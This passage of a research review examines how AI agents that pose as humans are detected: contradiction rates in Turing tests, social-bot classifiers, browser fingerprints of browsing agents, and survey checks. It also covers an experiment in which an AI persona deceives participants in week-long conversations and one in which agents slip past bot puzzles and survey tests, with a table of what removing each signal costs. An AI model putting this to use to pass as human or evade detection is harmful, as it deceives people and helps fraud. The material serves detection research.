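| Character.ai agent | 58% | 94% |

These figures are probably too high for small talk, since PICon's questions are designed to provoke contradictions. Even so, how well contradictions expose a machine depends on the agent. After 15 minutes, a judge who relied only on contradictions and used them as well as possible would be right about 82% of the time against an agent like Character.ai's but only 64% against one like DeepPersona's.

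Jones and Bergen's interrogators were right in only 41% of their 15-minute games against GPT-5. They missed a strong clue if GPT-5 contradicted itself as often as a Character.ai agent, but very little if it was as consistent as DeepPersona's agents. Jones and Bergen have published the full transcripts, so counting the contradictions in them would largely show which of these is true.

The model judges' performance is indirect evidence that contradictions were rare, at least in the five-minute games. Current models recognize most contradictions in a short conversation, as Lewis and colleagues found with GPT-5. If personas had often contradicted themselves in ways that people do not, Claude Opus 4.6 should have done better than 59% against them. This evidence is weak because Hager and colleagues asked the models which witness was human and did not tell them to look for contradictions.

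Judges also seldom look for inconsistencies. Consistency was the main basis of only 5% of judgments in the Finnish test, and most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk instead of testing details they had already heard. A judge who did find a contradiction might still draw the wrong conclusion, since the interrogators tended to take mistakes as a sign of a human.

In conversations of a few minutes, the rarity of contradictions seems to be a bigger obstacle than the judge's habits, because even a careful search would usually find none. The judge's habits matter more as conversations grow longer, because the judge has to return to the agent's earlier answers to catch a contradiction.

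None of these experiments taught its judges to do that. Jones and Bergen gave their participants no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't learn from wrong verdicts. They leave it to future research to test conversations of an hour or more, judges who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for accuracy, and practice with feedback. The interrogation methods that Kim and colleagues borrowed are an obvious thing to teach, though they take more time and persistence than most people would spend on someone they had met online.

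## What identifies AI agents already in use?

The detectors that researchers have built for agents in real use rely mainly on records such as the age of an account, the browser a visitor uses or the rhythm of someone's typing, and hardly any compare one statement with another. Social networks, websites and survey companies have such records, while a judge in a Turing test has only a short conversation to go on.

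### Social media accounts

Operators have sometimes exposed their own accounts by posting replies in which the model dropped its persona. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase common in ChatGPT's refusals, and described a network of 1,140 accounts that appeared to post text from ChatGPT. In May 2024, OpenAI reported a similar mistake by a Russian influence operation on Telegram. In one comment, the supposed author wrote that, as an AI language model, it could not take on the role of a 39-year-old Jewish man named Ethan Goldstein.

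A reader can spot a lapse like that in a single message, without remembering earlier ones. The phrase isn't conclusive, though, because many people were quoting ChatGPT at the time. The accounts Yang and Menczer studied also promoted the same few websites, which is evidence of shared control rather than a broken persona. OpenAI had evidence that readers of the comments lacked, because the operators were using its models.

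Yang and Menczer's accounts have since become training data for detectors. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, trained and tested a classifier on Fox8-23, a public dataset that pairs these accounts with 1,140 genuine ones. They also used BotSim-24, which has 1,906 AI-driven accounts from a simulated social network and 1,000 genuine ones. Their classifier draws on three kinds of data:

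- **Profile:** the account's name, biography, creation date, follower counts and settings.
- **Activity:** the order in which the account posts, reposts and replies. The software writes this as a string of letters and compresses it. A repetitive string such as ORPORPORPORP shrinks more than an irregular one.
- **Posts:** scores from two programs that estimate, from how predictable the wording is, whether a language model wrote each post.

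With all three kinds of data, the classifier correctly labeled 98.5% of the accounts in Fox8-23 and 97.5% of those in BotSim-24. Wang and colleagues then removed one or two kinds at a time.

| Data available | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile and activity | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Profile and posts | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Activity and posts | 92.8% | 78.3% |
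| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Activity only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Using only profile data, the classifier did as well as it did with all the data on one dataset and better on the other. This may be due more to how the datasets were built than to traits of AI agents. The genuine accounts in Fox8-23 come from collections that other researchers made several years before Yang and Menczer found the bot network, and the profile data include each account's creation date. The classifier could have learned to separate old accounts from new ones. In BotSim-24, it may have learned to recognize the simulation.

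None of TRACE-Bot's features compares what an account writes in one post with what it writes in another. If Daniel's account gave his birthday as March in one post and October in another, TRACE-Bot would score the wording of each post but miss the contradiction.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, asked how well a detector would work if operators could make their text look entirely human. The study used 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One classifier received 24 features of the account's history and profile, such as its age and the ratio of accounts it follows to its followers. Another received 12 features of the account's text, such as the number of links and hashtags. Katyal measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen person, where 0.5 is guessing.

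The history classifier had an AUC of 0.977, the text classifier 0.830, and a classifier with both sets of features 0.981. At the usual threshold, the history classifier wrongly flagged 3.4% of people and missed 11.8% of bots, compared with 13.0% and 32.2% for the text classifier. In the combined classifier, the twelve most important features all came from the account's history and made up 81% of the total importance. The most important was account age, which averaged about 1,430 days for bots and about 2,420 for people.

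Katyal then altered the bots' posts so that their links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters resembled people's. The text classifier's AUC on the held-out test accounts fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal instead replaced the text features with values drawn from human accounts, the AUC fell to 0.466, which is worse than guessing. The history classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981 in both tests because none of its features depend on what the account writes.

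These results probably overstate how useful account history is for detection. The data date from 2017–2018, before operators had capable language models, and 46% of the human accounts carried Twitter's verification badge, which few ordinary users had then. Reviewers also labeled the accounts by looking at their profiles, so a classifier trained on profile features may partly reproduce the reviewers' assumptions. The comparison also does not test contradictions as a signal, because the text features came from one biography and one post per account.

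Katyal does suggest using one kind of inconsistency, a break in an account's history. An operator can buy a years-old account to get past a check on account age. But if it carried posts about a quiet hobby for six years and coordinated political messages for the last six weeks, the change could expose the sale. A platform could look for such a break without deciding whether any two statements conflict. Katyal did not test this, and a break would show only that the account had changed hands. The new operator might be a person rather than an AI agent.

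### Agents that browse the web

An agent that opens web pages for its user leaves traces before it writes any text. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built websites to record these traces and sent six agents to them, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and the open-source OpenClaw. For comparison, they also sent older automation programs and visited the sites themselves. They analyzed 1,383 visits from January and February 2026.

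The sites recorded each visitor's internet address and the network it belonged to. They also recorded the opening message of the encrypted connection, which varies with the visitor's software, and what the browser reported about itself and its computer, such as the screen size, the number of processor cores and the permissions it granted. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, and no other visitor did.

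Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to name the tool behind each visit, or to recognize a human visitor. It was right 60% of the time using the network address, 45% using the connection message, 81% using both, 93% using only the browser's report, and 99.3% using all three. Agents running on their makers' servers were easiest to identify. Agents running on the user's own computer shared its address and often its connection details, so the classifier could identify them only from the browser's report.

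The contradictions that help here are between technical records. Crawl4AI, one of the six, gave a false, older browser version in the text it sent with each request, while the browser gave the true version to scripts on the page. Several agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to hide them, but in these tests it often made them easier to detect because the altered details did not fit together.

The 99.3% overstates how well a website could pick out agents among the public. All the human visits came from two Linux laptops, and the classifier was trained and tested on visits from the same tools. It can recognize products in its training data, but nobody has shown that it would recognize a new one or work across the variety of computers ordinary people use. A website that recognizes agents may also fail to block them. OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome got past every defense that Fayolle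 and colleagues installed, including puzzles designed to stop bots.

A browser fingerprint can show that a program is operating the page, but not who wrote the text. If a person copies Daniel's replies from a chatbot into a dating site, the browser fingerprint looks like any ordinary visitor's.

### Online surveys

Survey researchers used to treat coherent answers as a sign of a real respondent. Many of their quality checks are designed to catch people who click at random or contradict themselves, and simple bots tend to fail these checks.

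Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passes attention checks. The software gives OpenAI's o4-mini model a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income and home state, along with a record of the answers it has already given. On 20 standard checks, each repeated 300 times, the agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts.

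Its answers were also consistent across questions. Personas with higher incomes reported higher rent, and those with higher rent reported more bathrooms. An 88-year-old persona had three children but spent no time at children's sports events, because her children had grown up. Keeping a record of earlier answers in the context window was enough to produce this consistency, since a survey is much shorter than Ruth's two weeks with Daniel.

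Westwood found that the agent was right 74.8% of the time when asked for the capitals of all 50 states, which is unrealistically high for the general public and a possible sign of excess ability. But the agent also matched its knowledge to the persona, scoring 95.5% for personas with postgraduate degrees and 30.0% for those who had not finished high school.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate how many such agents real surveys contain. They tried 12 tests on 211 people surveyed in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of the commercial agents failed. The most effective test measured typing, including speed, evenness and the number of keystrokes. The other four used hidden instructions that a program reads but a person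 cannot see, tasks that are easy for a model and nearly impossible for a person, or a commercial bot check.

None of these five tests checks for incoherence. Zhang and colleagues point out that the tests rely on differences in how agents do a task, not on the assumption that agents do it worse. Some of the seven other tests caught almost no agents, and the rest were too hard for people.

Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 100% of the agents given ordinary instructions. On seven commercial platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not clearly different from the in-person rate. Some respondents who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text, so these rates do not give the exact share of agents.

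An earlier study, funded by Prolific, gives the most direct evidence about inconsistency. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses showed low consistency, comprehension and honesty. Three AI chatbots took the same survey and did far better than the flagged responses, outperforming people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, who led the study and works for Prolific, concluded that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

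If Gordon is right, an incoherent respondent is more likely to be a simple script or a careless person than a language agent. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders cannot examine its detection tool. But the finding that chatbots performed well doesn't depend on that tool, and it agrees with what Westwood found.

People can also look like bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Leib Litman's research on apparent bots in paid surveys. Many were people in other countries who spoke little or no English and wanted the payment. These respondents could easily contradict themselves without using AI.

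Consistency may be more useful across many surveys than within one. *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), by the survey company Verasight, describes how the company checks that a member's age, voter status and family size stay the same from one survey to the next. An agent with no record of its earlier surveys could fail such a check, as could a person who lies to qualify for more surveys. Verasight is describing its own product, and 8.6% of its respondents failed Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the check evidently doesn't exclude everyone who looks like an agent.

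*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. It distinguishes a person who uses AI to help with answers, an agent that completes one survey from a link, and an agent that stays on a survey platform as a member for months. Westwood showed that the second is possible. The third would also have to build a believable account history and pass checks on devices and long-term behavior, and nobody in this debate has tested whether an agent can do that. Two of the five people who wrote the reply have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

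Even perfect consistency wouldn't make an agent's answers worth having. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) observe in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an agent that has never used shampoo can answer questions about it fluently, and that nothing in the answers reveals this.

### Long fraud conversations

Inconsistencies should be most likely to expose an AI agent during a long deception. In a week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the agent forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time to someone it already knew. It made excuses, such as being forgetful that day, and the participants accepted them. Participants trusted the AI partner more than a human one.

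The agent's memory was simple. Each morning, the software gave the model its backstory, a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages. Gressel and colleagues also wanted the persona to have small contradictions and lapses of memory, because they considered language models too consistent to be believable.

Participants sometimes suspected that they were talking to an AI, but usually because their partner knew so much. One participant became suspicious because the answers were so kind and asked whether the partner was using AI, but believed the partner's explanation that he was typing between work projects.

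When the researchers revealed after the experiment that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret earlier oddities once they know the answer. That can explain why the signs seemed obvious afterward, but participants could not have chosen so accurately unless the conversations contained usable evidence. Some of that evidence may have been the agent's unusual attentiveness rather than its mistakes. Choosing between two partners is also easier than judging one.

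Inconsistency is harder to interpret in real fraud because human scammers can be inconsistent too. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance scams, most of them trafficking victims forced to do the work. Workers keep up dozens of conversations at once, several may share one persona, and a senior colleague takes over to extract the money. A scam victim whose online partner forgets about her brother or suddenly changes style may be hearing from a different worker.

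Many of these conversations are also partly written by AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers commonly pasted in the victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had the model translate and polish their own. None of the insiders described an agent that ran the whole trust-building stage alone, mainly because forced labor was still cheaper. If Daniel belonged to such an operation, his forgetfulness would give Ruth good reason to suspect fraud, but it would not help her much in telling whether he was a model or a tired worker.

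Automatic filters didn't detect the frauds either. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-scam conversations and ran them through tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google that check for harmful content. The tools flagged between 1.6% and 18.8%, and always for the wrong reason, such as treating friendly teasing as harassment. They process each message separately, so they would also miss a contradiction between two messages. Gressel and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across the whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money, which would detect a scam whether a person or an agent was running it.

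### What each observer can see

These detectors differ mostly because their users have different records. Ruth sees everything Daniel writes to her. She is the only observer who knows what she told him, so she can notice if he forgets a brother she mentioned or uses an outdated address. But she can't see how old his account is, what device he uses or what he writes to anyone else.

Website operators and survey companies see visitors' devices, connections and typing, often from a single visit. A company with long-term members can compare each member's answers over months.

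A social network has years of records from many accounts, including when they post and which of them act together. It could also look for the same invented details in different accounts. The earlier experiments with numbers and Hangman showed that models asked to pick a secret often make the same choices, so two accounts that use the same model may invent similar pasts. If a dozen accounts all claimed to be carpenters who had a daughter named Ellie and once spent a summer in Lisbon, that would be much stronger evidence than one contradiction. But the platform can only compare text it can read, and scammers often persuade their targets to move to an encrypted messaging app.

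The company that supplies the model may see the persona prompt itself, unless the operator runs an open-weight model on private machines.

The operator sees the most, including the persona, any private notes and every draft before it goes out. Operators of honest agents have the same need to catch drift as operators of dishonest ones, and some tools already exist. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a monitor for coding agents that works without access to the model's weights. Its users write short descriptions of good behavior, such as checking that a website works after an update, and of known mistakes, such as assuming that it does. An embedding model then measures how closely each new request resembles them:

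drift(q) = score⁺(q) − score⁻(q)

Here q is the request, score⁺ is its average similarity to the three closest good examples, and score⁻ is its average similarity to the three closest mistakes. If the similarities are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.38 for the good examples and 0.48, 0.45 and 0.42 for the mistakes, the score is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. That is below the threshold of −0.032, so the software adds a warning to the agent's context.

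The monitor had an AUC of 0.83 on requests from real Claude Code sessions. The wording of the examples mattered most. In tests on 100 invented requests, general maxims did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51, while full sentences about concrete tasks reached 0.79.

The monitor predicts from the user's request that the agent may be about to repeat a mistake. It never examines the agent's replies, so it would not notice if Daniel began writing numbered lists. Its warnings made the six models significantly less likely to fabricate things but had no clear effect on the other three behaviors that Wang measured. The tailored reminders that Leins and colleagues tested would be more useful for keeping a persona steady, because they respond to what the agent has written.

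### How easily each signal disappears

The signals differ greatly in what it would cost an operator to remove them.

| Signal | Who can see it | What removal costs |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal posted in the persona's name | Any reader | Very little, since the operator only has to read the messages |
| Forgotten facts and contradictions | The conversation partner, or a platform that can read the messages | Moderate, since memory software prevents many but not all |
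| Wording typical of a model | Any reader, or a detector | Low to moderate |
| Typing, browser and connection traces | The website or survey company | High, and clumsy attempts create new conflicts |
| Account age and history | The platform, and partly the public | High, since the operator has to wait or buy an old account |

The survey experiment gives the clearest measure of the time and money needed to evade detection. Six experts built agents to get through the survey by Zhang and colleagues without knowing which tests it contained, and the tests caught every agent. Another designer, who knew all the tests and could practice on them, built an agent that was never caught, though the designer did not try to evade the commercial bot check. This agent took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1.

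A signal that is expensive to remove can protect a survey, but it protects much less where the rewards are larger. Victims of romance scams often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a scam operator could easily afford a six-dollar agent.
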